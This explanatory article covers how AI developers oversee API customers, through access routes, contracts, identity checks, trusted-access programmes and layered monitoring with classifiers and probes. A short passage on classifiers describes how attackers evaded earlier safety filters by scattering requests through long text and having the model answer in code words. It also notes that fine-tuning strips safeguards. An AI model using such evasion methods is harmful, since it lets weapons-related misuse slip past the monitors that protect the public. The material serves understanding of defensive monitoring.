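# How AI developers monitor API customers and fine-tuning partners

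## Who uses a developer's model, and what the developer can see

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models through their own apps, ChatGPT and Claude, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back. An organisation or person that buys API access is an API customer. Many API customers use the model to build products for other people. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, includes examples of early users of its models. Snap put a chatbot into Snapchat, the grocery service Instacart planned a shopping assistant, and the study platform Quizlet launched an AI tutor.

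The people who use such products are end users. The developer usually has no direct contract with them and does not know their names. Some end users and some API customers will try to get help with fraud, malware or worse. Each developer publishes a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models, and has to enforce it on people it sees mostly through someone else's software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the developer, the company that deploys the model, the end user and the person who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) as separate possible adversaries, because each can attack at a different point.

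### One question from a pupil

Pennyfield, an invented company, sells a science tutoring app to secondary schools and runs it on a developer's model. Owen, a fifteen-year-old with homework on acids, asks the app what happens if you mix bleach with acid and how much would be dangerous. He may want the answer for his worksheet, or he may be planning to mix them.

So far, only Pennyfield has any information about Owen. He signed in with a school account, so it has his name, school, year group and everything he asked last week.

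Pennyfield's server puts the question into a request, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps a page of the textbook. It adds standing system instructions, which Pennyfield wrote to make the model act as a patient tutor and keep to the syllabus. It also attaches an API key, a secret code that links the request to Pennyfield's account. Pennyfield doesn't have to send anything about Owen. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier, a stable pseudonymous code for each end user. Without one, requests from every pupil in every school are identified only as Pennyfield's.

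The developer receives all of this text. It knows the customer from the account, and it can work out from the system instructions that the product is a tutor for teenagers. It can run the request through a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The main model then generates an answer.

To get something from outside, such as a diagram from Pennyfield's question bank, the model usually outputs a tool call, a structured instruction that Pennyfield's software carries out, and Pennyfield sends the result back in another request. The developer sees the call and whatever result comes back, but not what the software did in between. This matters a good deal when a tool sends emails or moves money, though hardly at all for a question bank.

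The finished answer goes to Pennyfield, which can display, trim or suppress it, and the developer does not learn which. After Owen reads the answer and closes his laptop, neither company knows whether he fills in the worksheet or goes to the cupboard under the sink.

Pennyfield can tell Owen from his classmates, but it sees only its own traffic. The developer sees traffic from all its customers, so it could notice the same odd question arriving through five different products, but it could not tell whether one person or five had asked it.

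### Routes to the model

Pennyfield uses the direct API. It signed up with the developer, which holds its account and billing details and receives every request. Even with this information, the developer can find it hard to know who a customer is. Proposals for know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier verifies a buyer's identity, originally focused on companies that rent computing power to train models. Those buyers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs. Ansari points out that a seller of API access instead has to handle a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

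Pennyfield could instead have used the same model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the developer sees much less. Under earlier terms for Bedrock, Anthropic received usage data from Amazon, such as the volume of a customer's use or a notice that someone had submitted harmful content, but no prompts or outputs. The terms for Vertex customers that Anthropic (2024) published in March of that year also excluded prompts and outputs, and gave only volume as an example of what Google passed on. The cloud company is therefore better placed than the developer to notice Owen's question.

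A reseller handles the order and the payment, and may leave the technical path unchanged. Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, carries contracts for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic still binds government customers who order through Carahsoft to its usage policy. Under the Carahsoft version of its agreement, OpenAI creates the workspace and organisation ID when a customer's affiliate places its own order. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits reselling or proxying access to Claude without permission, including through services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. If someone resells access anyway, the developer sees traffic from many unrelated people under one account.

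Trusted access gives vetted customers capabilities or looser safeguards that other customers do not get. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program work this way, as does OpenAI's special access programme for the life sciences. Because customers have to apply, the developer learns more about them, though not necessarily more about what they do with the model's answers.

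The developer normally hosts a fine-tuned model itself, so it can see both the training data and the later traffic. But the training may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model, although controls on the platform can persist.

A developer can't monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they can run it on their own machines without sending the developer anything. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, one reason it gave for selling access instead of releasing the model was that nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses. OpenAI published its speech-recognition model, Whisper, in September 2022 and started selling access to a version of it in March 2023. It receives the audio of those who pay for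 the API but nothing from those who run their own copy.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, but individual contracts can differ. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer stores no prompts or outputs after the model responds, so it cannot review them later.

| Route | Customer's identity | End user's identity | Prompts and outputs | System instructions | Tool calls | What happens afterwards in the world |
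|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Account and billing details | No, or a pseudonymous code | Yes | Yes | The call and any result sent back | No |
| Cloud platform | Partly; the cloud company holds the account | No | Often not; usage data instead | Often not | Often not | No |
| Authorised reseller | Usually, through the order or account | No, or a pseudonymous code | Yes, if requests go to the developer | Same as prompts | Same as prompts | No |
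| Trusted access | Yes, with details from the application | Only if the programme asks for it | Usually | Usually | Usually | Only what the customer reports |
| Fine-tuned model hosted by the developer | Yes | No, or a pseudonymous code | Yes, and the training data | Yes | The call and any result sent back | No |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column is nearly empty, and better software will not fill it. A developer can read a phishing email that its model wrote and still not know whether the customer sent it to ten thousand pensioners or used it in staff training.

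### How the rules reach the end user

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits input to its models, expressly including the end users of other companies' products. Some prohibitions apply to everyone, such as those on weapons development, malicious code, sexual content involving minors, and fraud. Other rules depend on the use. Pennyfield must tell pupils that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface, and must follow separate guidelines because it serves minors. Homework help carries no further conditions. But if Pennyfield began grading written exams that decide who graduates, a qualified person would have to review each grade before anyone acted on it, and the pupil would have to know that AI was involved. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend, or end their access. It may also agree different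 restrictions with certain government customers.

Owen has probably never heard of this policy and has signed nothing with the developer, but the developer's contract with Pennyfield makes Pennyfield responsible for what he does. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer and its users may use the model only in line with the usage policy, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and what it uses the service for. Anthropic may suspend the customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules, so the whole company could in principle lose access because of one pupil.

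OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 sets out much the same arrangement. The customer is responsible for everyone who uses the service through its application, must not permit end users to break OpenAI's policies, and may not buy, sell or transfer API keys. It also may not let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent, a clause that Pennyfield's lawyers would need to read carefully. If an end user with their own account commits a breach, OpenAI can first ask the customer to suspend the account, then suspend it itself if the customer is slow to act. The agreement limits what OpenAI may do with customers' content, but allows it to use that content for purposes that include enforcing its policies and preventing abuse, which gives it a contractual basis for monitoring.

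Some developers require customers to pass duties on to their own end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers who use its feature for creating synthetic voices from written descriptions to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and to make their end users do the same. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states in a customer agreement that letting a customer serve end users creates no direct contract between xAI and those users. Anthropic's 2024 Vertex terms required customers only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure their users complied.

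Financial liability reinforces these duties. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that broke the usage policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and cover the loss, and the contract's cap on liability does not apply. OpenAI has a similar clause, which covers claims about the customer's application generally. This gives a firm like Pennyfield a good reason to police its own pupils, but it does little to deter a fraudster with a stolen credit card, since anyone seeking payment is unlikely to collect from him.

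Current contracts impose many duties on customers, some of them specific. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, called developers' safety requirements for third parties "almost nonexistent" and thought them far weaker than the already minimal measures in the developers' own products, which is too harsh a description of these contracts. But the developer cannot see whether customers keep most of their duties. Pennyfield's notice that pupils are talking to an AI appears on Pennyfield's screen and never passes through the API. Neither does the human-monitored reporting channel that OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to set up. A few customers get closer attention. OpenAI worked with Khan Academy, a non-profit whose AI assistant tutors students, on safeguards fitted to that product, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*. For other customers, the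 developer has only the signed agreement and the API traffic to go on.

### From reviewing applications to watching traffic

OpenAI once checked each product in advance. It opened its API, which ran GPT-3, as a private beta in June 2020 and required a "production review" before any application could go live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI considered a product open-ended if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred products with a narrow topic, limits on length, filters, restricted access or a human in the loop. Pennyfield would have done reasonably well under these criteria.

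For a time, OpenAI used a form that required applicants to send a demonstration video of up to two minutes for each feature. Each video had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants also stated how much an end user could type and how much the model could return, and listed their safeguards. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, further questions or a refusal.

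This kind of review stops an honest company from launching a badly designed product, such as one with no safeguards, and it stops an applicant who openly describes a forbidden use. It does little against applicants who lie or who change the product after approval, and it cannot show what end users will type once the product is live.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In November 2021 the company dropped its waiting list, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) still described checking applications before they went live, although accounts of this period sometimes suggest that review had ended.

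A pre-launch form can cover only the dangers its designers have thought of, and OpenAI had misjudged which abuses to prepare for. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by OpenAI's Miles Brundage and colleagues, reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had expected political disinformation above all, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments. It had capped the length of outputs because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations.

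OpenAI ended pre-launch review in steps. The change log in its *Usage policies* records a new review process on 25 October 2022. At that stage, customers could launch as soon as they had submitted a registration form, provided that they complied with policy and sent an ID for each end user. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration as well and turned to "a combination of automated and manual methods" of monitoring. It announced the change more widely on 1 March 2023, when it listed the removal of pre-launch review among its improvements for developers and credited better automated monitoring.

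A spokesperson explained the change further in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*. Reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, while developers waited in a queue for a decision on their ideas. OpenAI would now monitor traffic and investigate products that looked problematic. TechCrunch added a commercial motive, since an automated system lets a company under pressure to make a profit take on more customers. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. OpenAI also told developers that it expected the new method to prevent misuse more effectively, according to a notice quoted in the developer forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. It gave no figures to support this in the notice or in the March announcement.

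Monitoring can catch much of what review could not, such as applicants who lied, products that later changed, and end users who misuse a legitimate app. But it works on requests that people have already sent, so the user receives the answer unless the system blocks it immediately. Monitoring also depends on the developer seeing the text, which it does not on some cloud routes. Developers still require advance approval for a few sensitive purposes. The verification programmes are one example, and OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses.

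### How good is a detector?

Once a company relies on monitoring, most arguments about its safeguards involve four quantities. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags. A detector that flags most of the people who are planning to gas someone has high recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, such as Owen's homework. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it matters most to the employee who has to open each one. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are harmful.

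The false positive rate is easily confused with precision. When the base rate is low, meaning few pupils are guilty, a detector may flag only a tiny fraction of the innocent pupils, yet almost all the pupils it flags can still be innocent. OpenAI's old review had a mild version of this problem, since most applications in the queue were acceptable and only a few were bad.

The base rate also depends on whether a company counts harmful requests, harmful accounts or harmful training jobs, because one abusive account may send thousands of ordinary requests and only a handful of bad ones. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that it was hard to classify even single outputs reliably. Recall is the hardest of the four to establish, because a developer would have to know about the harmful cases that its detector missed.

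## Checking customers before they get access

Know-your-customer checks at sign-up screen people before they have sent a prompt. Few of these people intend harm, so most of the burden falls on honest customers, whether or not the checks stop anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic ask little of customers at first and more of those who want access to more dangerous capabilities.

### From a phone number to a passport

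When Pennyfield opened its account, it entered a payment card and a code sent to a phone. OpenAI can send such a code over WhatsApp instead of by text message in twelve countries, including India, Nigeria and Ukraine, according to its *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*. These checks prove that somebody could pay and could read messages sent to that number, but not who they are or that the card is theirs. They take an honest customer about a minute, and a fraudster not much longer. Okta, which sells login software, examined an AI video service with free trials and found more than 105,000 apparently automated attempts to sign up, from only 251 internet addresses.

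In April 2025 OpenAI added organisation verification because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, according to a support page quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. The check relied on one person's government ID, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that verification gave access to OpenAI's most advanced models, but that not every organisation was eligible.

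OpenAI now verifies businesses and individuals separately, and may ask for either check or both. For businesses, *API Organization Verification* lists the legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the applicant may act for the company. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the company for risk. These checks prove that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it, but not that it does what it claims, since a fraudster can register a company too. Because each person can verify only one account or organisation, someone who runs two small companies has to choose between them.

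An identity check ties an account to a person. Anthropic began introducing one in April 2026, using Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie taken on a phone. Scans, digital IDs and student cards aren't accepted. Users may face the check when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks on the platform. If the check works, it shows that the person on camera matches a genuine document, but not what they plan to do or who will use the account later.

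The main drawback of these checks for honest customers is the loss of privacy. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires. OpenAI also uses Persona for some business checks, so a breach at Persona could expose customers of both developers. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports wider unease about concentrating identity data in this way, and adds that Anthropic has not said what share of its users will be checked.

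Honest customers also fail identity checks. On OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge admitted submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and then found that OpenAI would not let the organisation try again. Another developer reported being rejected after the process had appeared to succeed, in the thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules leave little room to correct a mistake, because staff cannot manually override a result or give further details of a decision. Rejected customers keep the access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form.

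### Where the customer is, and who owns it

OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where it supports API access, and may block anyone who uses the API, or offers it to others, anywhere else. This also excludes legitimate businesses in unlisted countries. Documents, billing details and network addresses give some evidence of where a customer is, but they don't prove where the person reading the answers is.

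A company's registered address can also be misleading, because its owner may be somewhere else. In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its restrictions on subsidiaries with links to unsupported regions such as China, which Okta interprets as a move against the grey market in access. To enforce a rule like this, a developer has to find out who controls the company that signed up. A subsidiary can lose its account because of where its parent is, even if it has done nothing wrong. The developer can learn who formally controls a customer, but not whether an employee passes the access on.

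Governments can also limit access. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down, according to the timeline in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Later that month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A nationality rule is much harder to apply than a country list, because a developer can verify a company thoroughly without learning the citizenship of the employees who use the model.

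### What the customer wants it for

OpenAI used to ask every applicant what its product was for, but now asks only customers who want something sensitive. Organisations that want to use its general models for biology can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must prove who they are and what institution they belong to, and their research purpose must fit that institution's mission. A vaccine institute could easily justify a request for help with vaccine design, while Pennyfield, which sells homework help, would find it hard to explain why it needed the same thing.

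This review, like the old production review, can't establish that everyone at the vaccine institute will keep to the plan, so OpenAI makes the customer responsible for some of the oversight. The organisation must attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. If it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also pay for third-party claims that arise from misuse of its credentials, and accept that OpenAI can suspend it without a refund at OpenAI's sole discretion. A university with a compliance office can meet these requirements, but a start-up with four biologists may have no one to handle them.

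### Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak Access, goes furthest in tying approval to a particular piece of work. The company split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

Suppose Marta, Pennyfield's security engineer, wants to know whether an outsider could read pupils' records. She needs no special approval to have a general model review the company's code, suggest patches and think through likely attacks. But some requests she makes for her work, such as to take apart a piece of malware or write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), look much the same as an attacker's.

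Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI lists analysing malware, sorting reported vulnerabilities by urgency, responding to incidents and checking that patches work as defensive work. Marta could analyse her malware sample under Blue. GPT-6 Astra and several newer models keep their standard safeguards under Blue.

Daybreak Red covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit development and controlled research into new vulnerabilities. It also reduces refusals on Astra and gives every Red organisation a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities.

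Both tiers keep some safeguards. Customers may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but the approval does not specify those systems to the model. OpenAI tells customers whose software can take sensitive actions to check each proposed tool call against what they have permission to do, and to block the action if nobody can review it. Marta's approval would not stop her from testing a rival tutoring company instead of her own, so OpenAI would have to notice that in her traffic.

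An organisation applies through a form, and Persona emails the contact named in it to verify the business. OpenAI then checks the organisation's eligibility and suitability and decides whether to offer Blue, Red or both. After approval, the owner of the customer's API organisation must still switch Daybreak on for a particular project, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide. Red also requires single sign-on, which routes every login through the customer's identity system. The guide includes a test prompt that requests an exploit for a known flaw in a web framework. If the setup is correct, the model may build an exploit that runs only on the local machine, or it may decline and offer a tool for detecting the flaw.

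Blue approval applies only to the authorised person or service, in a specified workspace or API project, on specified models and product surfaces (such as the API or OpenAI's coding tool Codex). OpenAI places similar limits on Red. The science tutor that Owen uses for homework also runs on Pennyfield's account, so if approval covered the whole company, he could ask the tutor for a working exploit. OpenAI excludes customer-facing traffic from approval, and Pennyfield can keep that traffic separate by giving Marta's team its own project, without opening another account.

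OpenAI doesn't explain each of the other limits, but their purposes follow from how it describes the system. If approval belongs to named users, Pennyfield can remove Marta's when she changes jobs. Separate approval for each model prevents permission to use a weaker one from carrying over to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also applies different safeguards in Codex and the API, so a review of one doesn't establish what is safe in the other. With the newest models, an approved customer must also explicitly turn on reduced refusals, which keeps ordinary work under the usual safeguards.

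For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires API customers to use an IP allowlist, a list of internet addresses from which it will accept requests. A thief who used Marta's valid API key from an address not on the list would get an error. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the list can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges and doesn't replace careful storage of keys. It covers only API requests, not logins to the website where customers manage their accounts. It also doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside Pennyfield's network, because their requests come from an address on the list.

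People working alone can apply for Blue but not for Red. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device used to log in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key makes an account much harder to steal, but OpenAI warns that anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. After correcting a fault in its own verification process, OpenAI apologised and removed access from the affected Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back.

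### Biology and Mythos

OpenAI runs a separate access programme for its most capable biology models, the GPT-Rosalind family. At its launch in April 2026, the programme admitted only qualified enterprise customers in the United States. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments, as The Decoder reported. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

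OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery, the lower tier, covers everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research, the higher tier, opens more capable models for frontier biology. The paper describes stricter monitoring for Discovery than for Research, so customers who pass the harder review are supervised less closely. That makes sense if the review is good at identifying trustworthy laboratories, but otherwise OpenAI has relaxed its monitoring where a mistake would do the most damage.

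Rosalind approval depends more on institutions than Daybreak approval does. Laboratories at American universities get approval through the scientist who leads the lab, and one lab's approval does not cover the rest of the university. Rosalind has no equivalent of the individual Blue user, probably because freelance bug hunters are a normal part of cybersecurity, while most serious biology needs a laboratory. As with Daybreak, customers may use the models only internally, and API access needs separate approval.

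Anthropic first offered its Mythos models, which are especially capable in cybersecurity and biology, to selected defenders by invitation through Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access this way in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. It has since added Mythos 5.2 to the program, and life scientists can also get access to that model through a separate verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days.

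The cyber programme has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only the first. An organisation submits one application describing its security work and attesting to its security controls, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier it qualifies for. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier without a new review for current models.

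The two developers treat products for outside customers differently. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from serving anyone else and sends companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an approved organisation can apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff use the model and the customer receives only a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. It also asks customers on cloud platforms to link their cloud account to a verified Anthropic account, and those on Google's agent platform to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. This restores some of the visibility that a developer normally loses when customers use its models through a cloud platform.

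| Programme | Who can apply | What approval opens | Serving outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some general models | Only through the partner programme |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on more general models | Only through the partner programme |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for biology | Only uses in the approved application |
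| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and laboratories at US universities | Specialised biology models | No |
| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Fewer blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | Managed services, after separate approval |

### Verified accounts in other people's hands

All of these checks cover the customer who applies, not the people who may buy resold access from that customer. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising resold access, with discounts of 70 to 90 per cent common in the wider market. One service accidentally revealed that it had 881 users. Even if its operator had shown Anthropic a genuine passport, Anthropic would have learned nothing about those users. Some buyers want a lower price, some live where the developer doesn't sell access, and some want to stay anonymous. Rival developers also have reason to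 collect a model's answers through accounts that hide their identity, as in the distillation campaigns of February 2026.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem without the customer's consent. If Pennyfield passes every check honestly and somebody then steals its key, the developer goes on treating the thief's requests as Pennyfield's. When organisation verification appeared, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can hijack a verified user's credentials, and she called the new check a "baby step". Strict vetting may even make theft more attractive, because an account with Daybreak Red is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

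Developers can make stolen credentials less useful. OpenAI relies on hardware keys for individuals and an IP allowlist for its most capable cyber model. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, and until then their keys expire every seven days. Okta recommends a similar change across the industry, because a permanent key keeps working for anyone who copies it. None of these measures prevents a customer from deliberately giving someone else access, which only monitoring can detect.

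### Who decides who is trusted

The title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) states the main objection to these programmes. Security companies used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure. If the best models now find flaws faster than people can, a company's prospects also depend on whether Anthropic and OpenAI give it access. Nobody elected these developers to choose among defenders, and they have commercial interests in the outcome. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors when it expanded Daybreak. Anthropic runs its own Claude Security product on Mythos 5.2, but under its October rules it was not yet reviewing applications from outside firms that wanted to build comparable products for their customers.

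The developers reply that wide release would be worse. Releasing Mythos widely would require safeguards that block attackers without hindering defenders, and Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. It proposed widening access in steps, giving priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of important open-source software, and safety testers. Anthropic has since released its Fable models to the public, with protections that block risky requests or route them to a weaker model. Because those protections also hinder legitimate security work, Anthropic still offers a less restricted version to vetted users.

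This is a good argument for checking customers before giving them access, and the record partly supports it. Anthropic's programme began as an invitation-only group and opened to independent researchers within months, and anyone can still use the public models to review their own code. It is a weaker argument for letting the developer alone decide who gets access. The US government already shares that decision for Anthropic's highest tier, which addresses the worry about private power but creates a new one for defenders in countries that Washington does not favour.

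OpenAI and Anthropic describe what they consider when choosing applicants, but neither publishes a scoring system or threshold that would let Marta predict their decision. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor seems likely to favour large, well-connected defenders over small ones, though their work may be no safer. Anthropic gives more detail. It may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm, and it considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access. It takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

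If she were refused, she would have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed Daybreak verification, grant access themselves or give details of the checks behind the result. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI refers applicants to the instructions in their decision notice, and to support if the next step is unclear. Anthropic has an appeal form for people who believe it wrongly banned their account, but its guidance for applicants to the cyber programme lists possible reasons for refusal without describing an appeal. Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed explanation could teach a fraudster how to pass next time. Both companies could publish the number of applications, refusals and reversed decisions without that risk, but neither includes these figures in its guidance on these programmes.

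## Detecting misuse in customers' traffic

Once Pennyfield has an account, the developer's best evidence of what the company and its pupils are doing is the text they send. There is far too much of it for people to read, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, similarly capable model read everything could double the cost of running the service. Google DeepMind, where they work, runs cheap checks on all traffic and expensive ones only on the small part that needs them. OpenAI and Anthropic do the same.

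### From request to reviewer

Priya, another of Pennyfield's pupils, is revising for a biology test and asks the tutor how viruses get into cells. A filter that uses little compute scores her request, as it does every request. Because she asked about viruses, the filter may pass the exchange to a stronger model, which classes it as ordinary schoolwork, and Priya gets her answer.

If Priya had asked how to make a virus more dangerous, the developer could have withheld the answer. It would also have counted a flag against her safety identifier or, if Pennyfield sends none, against the whole company. Once an end user or an account has enough flags to cross a threshold, the developer may issue a warning, restrict access or have a person review the case.

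| Stage | Input | Output | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Every request, and often the answer | A score | Very low | Hardly any |
| Stronger model | The exchanges that the filter passes on | A verdict or a category of harm | High per exchange, but for a small share of traffic | Can hold up the answer |
| Running total | Flags from one conversation, end user or account | A level of risk | Very low | As long as the pattern takes to appear |
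| Threshold | The score or level of risk | No action, a block, a warning or a case for review | Almost none | None |
| Human review | Flagged conversations | A decision about the user or customer | Highest per case | Longest |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Anthropic ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records what a system would have done. The first filter sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger model, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

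The three developers use different rules for passing an exchange on. OpenAI's first biology filter checks only the topic, so it should send Priya's homework to the stronger model along with any real attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic's filter checks for signs of harm and should pass on less innocent biology. Google's researchers tested a filter with two thresholds, which clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. This saves the most money on obvious cases, but an innocent request with a very high score is flagged without the language model checking it.

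A detector trained on one kind of harm may be useless for another, and newer models need several detectors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* says OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High risk in both biology and cybersecurity. Marta's exploit code and Priya's virus question therefore need different checks, even if both go to the same model.

### Classifiers and language-model reviewers

The simplest detector is a text classifier trained on labelled examples. OpenAI offers customers a free one, the Moderation API, so Pennyfield could screen its pupils' questions itself before the developer sees them.

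Text that looks harmless alone can be harmful in context. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for prompts and a separate one for answers. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering the pieces of a request through a long, innocent text, and past the answer classifier by having the model answer in code words. The model also works less well under these disguises. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with another. But attackers could probably find disguises that impair the model less, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the prompt and answer together every few words as the model produces the answer.

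A language-model reviewer is a general model that receives the text with instructions for judging it. The developer can change the rules by rewriting the instructions, without training a new classifier. OpenAI's biology reviewer is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. It places each response in one of OpenAI's biosecurity categories. Help with attacks, or with evading the screening of DNA orders, counts as weaponisation. Detailed help with designing or growing a self-replicating agent is high-risk dual use, because a vaccine laboratory might need it as much as an attacker. General explanations, such as the one Priya wants, are low-risk.

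### Probes

A probe uses the main model's own calculations. As a model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many harmful and harmless prompts and train a very small classifier to tell the two apart. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results:

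score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of the prompt, and w is the set of weights. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the prompt.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the text through a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

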